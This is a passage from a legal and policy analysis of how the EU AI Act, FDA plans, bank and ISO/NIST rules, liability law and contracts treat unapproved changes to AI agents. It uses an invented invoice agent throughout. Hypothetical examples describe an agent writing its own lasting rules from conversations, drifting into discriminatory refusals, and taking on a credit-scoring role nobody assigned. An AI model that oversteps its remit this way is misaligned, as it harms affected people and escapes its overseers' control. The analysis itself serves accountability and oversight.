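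Suppose the company operates in the EU and gives the agent a second task, estimating whether self-employed tradespeople who ask for an advance before they start work could repay it. Because the company built the agent for its own use, it counts as the provider and must carry out a first assessment. The company's documents name the model and the data sources, and provide for a person to review every refusal.

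#### Which changes would count

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes sorting changes by where they occur: in the model, the system around it, safeguards such as filters, or the organisation, for instance in who oversees the system. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, and all three would benefit from a narrow definition. The categories are still useful for the advance-paying agent, but the answers below are interpretations of the text that no authority has confirmed.

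| Change | Where it occurs | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company moves to a newer model | Model | Substantial if accuracy shifts noticeably and the first assessment did not provide for the move |
| Staff connect a database of court judgments against debtors | System | Substantial, because the new data bring new risks |
| Nobody reviews refusals any more | Organisation | Substantial, because human oversight is one of the requirements |
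| Staff lower the score that an applicant needs, using a setting built for the purpose | System | Unclear: the risks may change although the code does not |
| The agent stores the note "Decorators rarely repay" | The agent's memory | Exempt only if the provider planned for such notes |
| A recession makes more tradespeople default | Outside the system | No modification, because the system has not changed |

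The definition leaves open how large an effect has to be. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is broader than the article. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. CERRE suggests asking whether the change significantly affects what the system does, or qualities such as bias and robustness.

The word "affected" also covers improvements. But the Act borrows the idea of substantial modification from EU product law, where the Commission's *Blue Guide* looks for a new hazard or a higher level of risk. On that reading, a more accurate model would not need a new assessment. However, a model can be more accurate on average and still raise the risk for some people. Suppose a new model lowers the overall share of wrong refusals from 6% to 4%, and a fifth of applicants are women. The share could still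 rise from 6% to 9% for women if it fell from 6% to 2.75% for men.

According to CERRE, the *Blue Guide* lets a manufacturer reuse old tests and documents in a new assessment for aspects that the modification does not affect. The company's list of what each control depends on would also help identify those aspects.

#### Who decides

Under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, for credit and most other Annex III uses. The company would therefore decide whether its own change was substantial and, if so, assess itself again. A national authority could later disagree, but it would first have to learn of the change, and a provider that considers a change insubstantial has little reason to draw attention to it.

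The provider also influences whether a later change needs new approval by deciding how much the first assessment covers. CERRE calls this a strategic choice. If the provider tests the agent with three models and documents the results, a later switch among the three is a planned change. A broad assessment costs more at the start, and it can only include changes the provider is able to test, which excludes models its supplier has not yet released.

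Even a trial of a new version may raise the question of whether new approval is needed. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If the company sent 5% of requests for advances to a new version, this could count as a test or as the use of a modified system. CERRE wants the Commission to settle which. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems with a registered plan and the consent of the people involved, which is much more than engineers usually arrange for a limited release.

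### Planned learning and unplanned drift

Article 43 contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The company could use this exception for the agent's memory. Its documentation might allow notes about how a tradesperson sends invoices, forbid notes about whole trades, and cap wrong refusals at 5%.

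Under such a plan, the note "Smith & Sons bill travel separately" is exempt. The note "Decorators rarely repay" falls outside the plan and may well be a substantial modification, because it changes how the agent treats a group of people. CERRE likewise reads the exception as covering only learning that stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

Drift is harder to classify. If the agent stores 100 notes, each allowed by the plan, and together they raise wrong refusals from 4% to 7%, the rate exceeds the ceiling, but there is no single change to assess and no date on which it happened. Small updates by people can add up in the same way. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra work. Lonkar's fixed reference version would serve the same purpose.

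Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes. A provider that cannot compare today's agent with the assessed one cannot tell whether it still complies, let alone prove it. It does not rule out agents that change, because a provider can make drift traceable. The paper recommends:

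1. saving dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals;
2. measuring its behaviour continuously against the version that went through the assessment;
3. starting a reassessment automatically when the difference passes a threshold;
4. deciding by a written procedure whether a detected change is a substantial modification.

Technical standards will give providers limited help with this. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards may presume that its system meets the requirements those standards cover. Nannini and colleagues found that the draft standards do not cover memory that builds up across sessions, tools an agent discovers while running, or agents that delegate work to other agents. Some of the drafts were confidential and may have changed since the paper appeared in April.

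#### A purpose that nobody chose

The second part of the definition, a change of intended purpose, works badly for agents. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Suppose the invoice agent has not been given its second job but can pay deposits when vendors ask. It stores notes about which self-employed vendors seem short of money and begins to refuse them deposits. It is now arguably assessing creditworthiness, a high-risk use, although the documents still describe an agent that matches invoices.

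CERRE considers the Act's rule on repurposed systems poorly suited to a case like this, because the rule depends on someone deciding to use the system differently. CERRE also notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare with. The invoice agent has none either, so there is no assessment to show whether a change was "foreseen or planned".

#### Changes that pass from one system to another

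A change that is harmless in one system can also cause harm through another system that relies on it. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates each patient's risk before an operation. The third monitors patients afterwards and uses the first system's estimate to set its alarm thresholds, which are looser for low-risk patients. The first system's supplier then recalibrates it with data from more patients, under a plan declared in advance. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But the third system now receives estimates on a different scale from the one its supplier tested, so it may miss patients who are getting worse.

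Nobody has modified the third system, so its supplier does not have to assess it again. If the four systems counted as one, the update would change that one system, and the change might be substantial. Nannini and colleagues raise the same question about an agent that delegates to three others. The four agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether each is a separate product, and the number of assessments would depend on that count.

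#### What monitoring covers

Providers of high-risk systems also have to run a post-market monitoring system, which Article 3 defines as collecting and reviewing experience from use to find any need for corrective or preventive action. This duty applies even without a modification, so it is the part of the Act that covers a recession, a fault on a supplier's servers or drift. The company would have to notice a rise in wrong refusals, whatever the cause, and act on it. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Systematic refusals of one ethnic group could be such a breach even if nobody had changed the agent since its assessment.

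### Dates, older systems and missing guidelines

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start to apply to Annex III uses.

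Systems already in service on those dates are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent that pays advances would be exempt if it started work in November 2027, but not if it started a month later. This gives companies a reason to release early and then put off improvements.

The exemption may not last long for an agent, because the company has to change models when the supplier retires the current one. It is uncertain whether a forced move to the successor is a significant change of design. Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an exempt system never had a first assessment in which a change could have been foreseen. Read strictly, the only remaining question is whether the new model affects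 the system's compliance or purpose, and it quite possibly does.

*Article 96*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the Commission to answer such questions in guidelines on the practical use of the rules on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described these guidelines as forthcoming. The Omnibus set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on regulated products, but no deadline for the ones on substantial modification. The Commission has published the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment, which help to decide whether a system is high-risk.

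CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not need new approval, written for engineers as much as for lawyers. One model it points to is EU guidance on medical devices, which has examples and a flowchart for software changes. The other is draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, where the test is whether an update introduces new ways to attack the product or makes known risks more likely or more serious. Neither covers systems that rewrite their own instructions.

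### Approving a range of changes: US medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For devices cleared by the most common route, the regulation covers a device that is "about to be significantly changed or modified". This wording implies somebody knows about the change before it happens.

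For software that learns, this would mean a new application for each significant update. Congress therefore allowed the FDA in December 2022 to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker may later make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. For invented software that marks suspected strokes on brain scans, they might contain the following:

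1. *The modifications.* The maker will retrain the software on scans from two more makes of scanner. The guidance asks for specific changes that the maker can test, and they must keep the device within its intended use.
2. *The protocol.* The maker sets out how it will collect the scans, retrain and test the software, release the update and inform users. The new version has to find at least 92% of strokes on a test set kept apart from the training data.
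3. *The impact assessment.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of the changes together.

The maker can release the retrained version if it finds 94% of strokes, but the plan does not cover the release if it finds 90%. The plan also would not cover support for a third make of scanner, so the maker would have to consider whether that change needs a new application under the ordinary rules.

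The approval therefore covers a range of future versions, including updates that the software installs automatically. This resembles the EU's exception for planned learning, with an important difference in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device is on sale, whereas an EU provider of a credit system writes the plan and assesses it alone. (For medical devices the EU also generally involves an outside body.)

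A plan does not help with changes that its owner doesn't know about. If the stroke software sent scans to a model on another company's servers, and that company replaced the model without telling the maker, the maker would not know to run the protocol. For the plan to work, the maker would need to pin the model version or regularly test whether the model had changed.

The FDA does not regulate invoices, but the invented company could use the same form for its own approvals. The finance manager could approve in advance any move to a newer dated model from the same supplier, if the new version makes at most 18 errors on the 590 held-back invoices and none on the cases about changed bank details. A model with a true error rate of 2% would meet the first condition about 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% only about 1.4% of the time. The change board would discuss the rule once, and new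 models would then be tested against it without another meeting.

### Banks

US bank supervisors rely on guidance about model risk, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. The 2011 version applied to quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a formula for the chance that a borrower defaults. It asked banks to validate each model before use, validate material changes, and review each model at least once a year. It also asked them to keep checking whether new products, clients or market conditions required adjusting a model, so a bank had to respond to such changes even if nobody had touched the model. The bank decided which changes were material, and its examiners could challenge the decision.

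In April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with the revised guidance that leaves out generative and agentic AI. The guidance therefore advises banks on when to revalidate a conventional formula for scoring loans, but not an agent that does the same job. A bank that uses an agent must still manage its risks, and supervisors can criticise it for controlling the agent badly, but neither the bank nor its examiner can point to a definition of a material change to a prompt or a memory.

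### General standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. The certificate covers the organisation's routines, so it does not show that any particular agent works.

The standard requires the organisation to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and act against harmful effects where necessary. It also requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. These clauses cover more than releases because they include unintended changes and changes that occur without being proposed. If the invoice agent stored the note "pay Halden Paper without the delivery record", the company would have to deal with the consequences once it knew about the note. It would decide for itself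 whether the note was a significant change, and the standard does not require any particular method of finding such notes.

NIST's security catalogue lets each organisation choose which types of change require impact analysis and approval. US federal systems also need a formal approval called an authorisation to operate. NIST's guide to the process, SP 800-37, calls for revisiting that authorisation after a significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. A new operating system is a typical example.

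This test can miss the changes that matter most for the invoice agent. If a new model misreads delivery records, the agent could overpay vendors, yet a security officer could reasonably find no significant change because passwords, access rights and personal data stay the same. Giving the agent permission to edit the vendor file would count, because it widens what the agent's account can do. NIST's planned volume on agents could specify how to treat prompts, memory and tools. Until it is published, each organisation has to extend the controls to them itself.

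### The invoice agent as it stands

Without its second job, the agent falls outside most of these rules. The table covers two changes from earlier in the year, the move to a new model and the note about Halden Paper that the agent wrote itself.

| Rules | Do they cover the agent? | New model | Halden note |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No, unless it assesses individuals' creditworthiness | Nothing required | Nothing required |
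| EU data protection law | Yes, if the company is in the EU and the agent handles data about people | Review any existing impact assessment if the risk to people changes | The same |
| FDA plans | No | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| US bank guidance | No; at a bank, the exclusion of agentic AI would apply | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if the company has adopted it | New risk assessment, if the company finds the change significant | Review of the consequences |
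| NIST controls | Only if the company has adopted them or a contract requires them | Impact analysis, if models are on the company's list of controlled changes | Probably nothing |
| US audit standards | Yes, if the company is listed in the US and relies on the matching for its accounts | New evidence that the matching works | The same, if the note changes the matching significantly |

For an ordinary private company that has adopted no standard, nothing in the table requires a test after either change, apart from the data protection review. Its contracts with customers or insurers, or its board's policy, might require one.

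For a listed company, the oldest rules in the table are the most demanding. The PCAOB's audit standards do not mention agents, but they require new evidence after a significant change to a control, no matter who made it. An auditor would face the same question whether a person skipped delivery records for one vendor or an agent did so because of a note it had written. But the auditor can ask for new evidence only after somebody has noticed the change.

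## Who is accountable for a change that nobody approved?

An auditor who asks for new evidence about a changed control expects somebody at the company to supply it. If the change has already led to a wrong payment, somebody also has to bear the loss. People call both of these "accountability", and they use the same word for the factual question of who made the change. The three senses are:

- *cause*: whose act or failure to act changed the agent;
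- *answerability*: who has to explain the change and put things right;
- *liability*: who pays for the harm.

### What an approval record settles

Suppose the finance manager asks that the invoice agent stop querying freight charges under $400, and the change board agrees. A month later the agent pays a $300 charge that the company did not owe. The change record shows who requested the new rule and who released it, which establishes the cause. The finance manager has to explain the payment because the request came from finance, and the loss comes out of the finance budget because the department accepted the risk. Most organisations have had little reason to separate the questions of what caused an error, who must explain it and who bears the loss, because they could answer all three from one document.

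If the agent writes the same rule into its own skill file, it causes the change but can't answer for it or be held liable, because it has no position in the company and no money. The log records when the file changed but not who accepted the risk, because nobody did. The company has to decide who is answerable and who is liable on other grounds, such as who chose to run the agent and who could have known about the change.

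### Many hands and the nearest person

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the common solutions of blaming the person at the top, who may have decided little, and blaming the whole organisation, which spreads responsibility until nobody feels it. He preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses that official. Ignorance is a weak excuse if the official should have known.

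His approach works well for the revised purchasing policy. The finance director signed it, a clerk uploaded it to a folder that an engineer had set the agent to read, and the finance manager had approved the agent. None of them knew that the new text would change a payment. But the clerk had no reason to think about the agent, whereas the finance manager had approved an agent that reads every file in that folder and could have foreseen that any upload would affect it.

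An organisation under pressure may blame the clerk anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the errors of the people at the controls, who had been working with confusing information from the machines.

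A reviewer could make the same mistake with the invoice agent's log. When the reasoning bug led the agent to overpay Halden Paper in April, the only person named near the payment was the clerk who had confirmed the freight charge. That was the only question she answered, and she never saw the delivery record. A reviewer who reads "approved by" next to her name could easily conclude that she approved the payment. The log can protect her if it includes the exact question she answered.

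### Three positions on who should answer

#### The operator, because it runs the agent

The company chose to let the agent pay vendors, saves its clerks' time by doing so, and can stop the agent at any moment. It is also the only party that a vendor or customer deals with. If it could escape accountability by pointing to an unapproved change, it would have less reason to look for such changes, and companies with the worst records could escape most easily.

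In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

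The tribunal decided liability without needing to know why the chatbot gave that answer. The cause might have been a new model or an edited prompt, or the answer might always have been wrong, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal is a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning applies at least as well to an agent that pays or refunds money.

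The main objection to holding the operator accountable is that it cannot see a supplier's changes, and a small operator can rarely persuade a large supplier to be more careful. These limits justify letting the operator recover its loss from the supplier afterwards, but they do little to justify making a customer like Moffatt find out which of several firms changed what.

#### The supplier, because only it saw the change

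A supplier knows what it released and when, and each test it runs or fault it fixes helps every customer. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents on the same harness, and each needs ten hours a month to test for faults like the reasoning bug. Together they would spend 10,000 hours a month, while a few engineers at the supplier could test idle sessions for all of them within a week. Anthropic needed more than a week to find that bug even with full access to its own code, so an outsider would have had little chance of finding it.

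*Mobley v. Workday*, a US case about software that screens job applicants, shows that a supplier may be liable to people other than its customers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, pursue a claim that Workday was itself liable for discrimination as the employers' legal agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Like *Moffatt*, the case was not about an unapproved change.

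A supplier knows much less about what its customers do. Shorter replies between tool calls may suit a programmer but harm an agent that has to give reasons for a payment. The supplier also doesn't decide whether an agent may pay $500 or $50,000 on its own. If it had to cover every loss resulting from an update, it would have to charge all its customers for the riskiest uses or forbid those uses. The supplier also had no part in the purchasing policy or the clerk's remark about the scanner.

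#### Whoever controls the part that changed

The third view divides responsibility by control. In the invoice agent, Anthropic would be responsible for the SDK, the vendor look-up provider for its tool, and the company for its instructions, documents, permissions and notes. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that laws which misdescribe agents will direct liability towards parties that do not control the relevant risks. In their view, control lies in system prompts, tool permissions, the restricted environment an agent runs in, and the code that drives its loop.

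They also claim that the AI Act's separation of provider and deployer collapses when a company takes an open model, adds its own loop and connects it to a live database. This goes too far, because the company in their example has developed a system for its own use and would count as the system's provider. Nannini and colleagues separate the roles more carefully. When an agent is built on another firm's model, the Act regulates both the model and the system, and the duties for each fall on whoever provides it.

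Control is harder to assign when several parties share it. The April overpayment depended on a bug in the SDK, a company setting that installed updates automatically, and a session that waited two hours for a clerk. If any one of these had been missing, the agent would probably have paid the right amount. A strict rule would also reward a company for giving up control, because a company that lets everything update itself controls very little. The rule works better if it also counts control that a party could reasonably have kept, for example by pinning the SDK version.

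These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each fits a different sense of accountability. The operator should explain and correct the change, since it can act at once and outsiders know where to find it. Control is a better basis for deciding who should ultimately bear the loss, provided the parties can prove who controlled what.

### Provider and deployer duties in the EU AI Act

If a software firm had built the agent that decides on tradespeople's advances and sold it to the company, the firm would be the provider under the AI Act and the company would be the deployer. The Act gives both of them duties, but the ones that matter here apply only to high-risk systems, and for uses such as credit they start on 2 December 2027.

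Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the company itself becomes the provider in any of these cases:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on the high-risk system. (A contract can allocate the duties differently.)
2. It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes one. Giving a general office assistant the job of deciding on advances would be an example.

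If the company's staff connect the purchased agent to a database of court judgments, the company probably takes over the firm's duties, including the conformity assessment. The firm would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would still have to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The firm does not have to cooperate in this way if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

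The staff who connect the database may not know that they have made their employer a provider. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require whoever modifies a system to tell the original provider. The original provider could therefore keep monitoring a system it is no longer responsible for, and the employer could keep assuming that it is doing so.

Article 25 depends on somebody making the modification. If the software firm replaces the model, it has made the change and remains the provider. If the agent stores the note "Decorators rarely repay", none of the parties the article lists has obviously done anything. On the most natural reading, the firm is still the provider, because no one has taken its place. But the note came from the company's data, and the company could have switched the memory off, so the firm could reasonably argue that the company modified the system by using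 it. No authority has settled this.

A deployer has the same duties no matter who changed the system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. So if an agent began to refuse tradespeople unfairly after a supplier's update, the company would have to stop it, even though the company had done nothing wrong. Having to answer for a change it did not cause is consistent with the argument for making the operator answer first.

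The company has to keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. That may be too short. If an update changes the agent's decisions in April and nobody notices until November, the company may already have lawfully deleted the April logs.

A list of job titles is not enough to prove oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls for a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers intervention, the route for escalation, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The invented company's table of who may freeze the agent would cover most of these items.

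### Product liability, updates and learning

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. The corrected text in EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) still gives the uncorrected date.

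The directive would not help the invented company recover an overpayment. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death or injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and loss of data not used professionally. Another invented example shows how it treats changes. An agent runs the heating in private homes, and its maker can send it updates. A family tells the agent that the bedrooms are too warm. It stores "keep bedroom heating off" and leaves the heating off through a hard frost, and a pipe bursts and ruins the floor.

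The family has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A court deciding whether the product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The maker would normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control, so the maker of the heating agent still has control.

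A stored note is neither an update nor obviously part of the software, so the maker might argue that the exception does not apply. But the preamble, in the version that the Council of the EU published, says that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the original edition, adds that manufacturers should remain liable for defects that arise later from "machine-learning algorithms" within their control. The family would probably win, though no court has yet applied these rules.

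Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, also treats the manufacturer's continuing control as the decisive factor, because it allows the manufacturer to correct what the product has learned. He would apply the learning criterion only to generative AI, which he says changes after release. For agents, the criterion should instead be whether the product as a whole keeps learning. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while customers use it, and the heating agent changed because its harness saved a note.

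Updates and learning also affect how long a manufacturer remains liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. If an update or the system's own learning amounts to a substantial modification, the law treats the product as newly on the market, and the ten years start again. A heating agent sold in June 2026 could therefore come under the new directive if it changes substantially in 2027. Izquierdo Grau doubts that a fixed period suits products that keep changing. When many small notes add up to a substantial change, nobody will have recorded the day the new period began.

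Operators can also count as manufacturers. A landlord does if they substantially modify the heating agent outside the maker's control and then put it into service. Where several parties are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any of them without working out which one caused the damage, and whoever pays can then seek a share from the others. A contract cannot limit the family's claim, though businesses can largely divide the cost among themselves.

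The rules on evidence put defendants with poor records at a disadvantage. Once a claimant shows a plausible case, the defendant has to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works.

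EU countries have to write all of this into national law by 9 December 2026. Fewer than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had drafts.

### What contracts can fix

For a loss like the company's, between two businesses and outside these rules, the contract with the supplier largely decides who pays. It could cover:

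- *notice*: which changes the supplier announces, and how long before they take effect;
- *testing and refusal*: access to the new version before the switch, and the right to stay on the old one for a time or to leave without penalty;
- *records*: a dated list of changes, the version that handled each request, and help with an investigation;
- *money*: who bears which losses, and up to what limit.

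The spring 2026 bug in Claude Code shows how much each term would have helped. Notice alone would probably have done little, because even an honest notice would have described the change as a harmless saving. A right to stay on the old version would have had the same effect as pinning the SDK, including the delay in getting repairs. Access to records would have helped most after the event, by showing which payments the agent had made while the bug was active.

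There is little evidence of what contracts now contain. The Legal 500's October 2026 summary of conference sessions warns that existing agreements may not provide adequate notice of changes or meaningful rights to assess them, and that an investigation may depend on contractual rights to a supplier's technical records, but it gives no figures. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their contracts clearly assign responsibility for safety-related updates and give them the information they would need to defend a claim, which suggests that lawyers expect to find gaps. The suppliers' public documents are firmer evidence. In them, suppliers promise a notice period before retiring a model, but not before changing the system prompt or servers. Large customers may have negotiated more, but those agreements are rarely public.

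The AI Act will require better terms for high-risk systems. The provider and anyone who supplies it with a model, tool or component will have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. A supplier that forbids high-risk uses of its system does not have to help a customer who becomes a provider, but CERRE points out that it is unclear whether the supplier must still make the written agreement.

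None of this covers the invoice agent, which is not high-risk, so the company has to negotiate. Its best chance is with the smaller firm that runs the vendor look-up, which could promise two weeks' notice of any change to the tool's description or data source. If a supplier won't change its terms, the company can keep every notice it receives and record its decision on each. It can also check whether its insurance excludes losses caused by AI.

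### One wrong payment, three versions

One of the ten boxes on the Halden Paper invoice is missing, and the company owes $3,500 but the agent pays $3,850. In each version below, who bears the loss matters only if the company cannot get the $350 back from Halden.

*The supplier's update.* On 2 April the reasoning bug in Anthropic's release removes the agent's conclusion about the missing box. The finance manager, who owns the agent, has to explain the payment to the auditor, correct it and look for others like it. Anthropic has to explain and fix the bug. The company bears the $350 unless its contract gives it a claim. This is tolerable for one small payment, because the company chose to let updates reach an agent that pays money. The case for making the supplier share the losses would be much stronger if the bug had affected thousands of customers.

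Even a perfect log leaves some doubt about the cause, because the agent also makes mistakes when nothing has changed. If the change adds errors without preventing any, the chance that it caused a given error is

share due to the change = (new error rate − old error rate) / new error rate

In the earlier example, the bug raised the error rate for invoices that wait more than an hour from 1% to 11%, so it caused 91% of those errors, which would persuade most courts. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 3% on all 800 monthly payments, it causes only 33% of the errors. The agent then makes about 24 wrong payments a month, eight of them because of the update. A court that asks whether the update more likely than not caused each error could reject the claim for all 24. A contract could avoid this by making the supplier pay a third of the losses from all of them.

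Finance uploads a policy that lets staff pay in full for a delivery up to 10% short, under a heading that limits the rule to goods sold by weight. The agent retrieves the rule without the heading and applies it to boxes of paper. The upload caused the change, but the finance manager is accountable for it, and the company bears the loss because no supplier caused the change. The company should not blame the clerk who uploaded the file, because the finance manager approved an agent that takes its rules from that folder without anyone checking new files first. The manager should correct that arrangement as well as the payment.

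*The stored memory.* On 2 June the agent pays Halden in full because it has a stored note to pay without the delivery record. The note came from the clerk's remark on 12 May, when the memory software turned a one-day exception into a lasting rule. Again the finance manager is accountable and the company bears the loss, because the company let the agent turn conversations into lasting rules without review. The company might have a claim against the maker of the memory software if that maker had promised to preserve the conditions attached to an instruction. The clerk is at fault only if she had no authority to make a one-day exception.

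| Version | Records that show the cause | Records that show who answers | Records that show who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's update | SDK version in the payment's manifest; the input the model received before it paid; the supplier's dated account of the bug | The approval that names the agent's owner; the date the company learned of the bug, and what it did next | The contract with the supplier; error rates before and after the update |
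| Uploaded policy | The upload log; the passage that retrieval placed in the input | The approval that lets the agent read the folder; the sign-off on the policy | Nothing further, because the loss stays in the company |
| Stored memory | The clerk's original message; the note with its date and source; the input on 2 June | The decision to let the agent store notes without review; the rule on which exceptions clerks may make | The contract for the memory software |

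Most of these records exist only if the company decided to keep them before the payment went wrong. The inputs matter most, because without them nobody can tell whether a stored note, a misread policy or an ordinary mistake caused the payment. Asking the agent why it paid can't replace these records, because the agent generates a new answer from its configuration at the time of the question, and by then it may have a different model and different notes.
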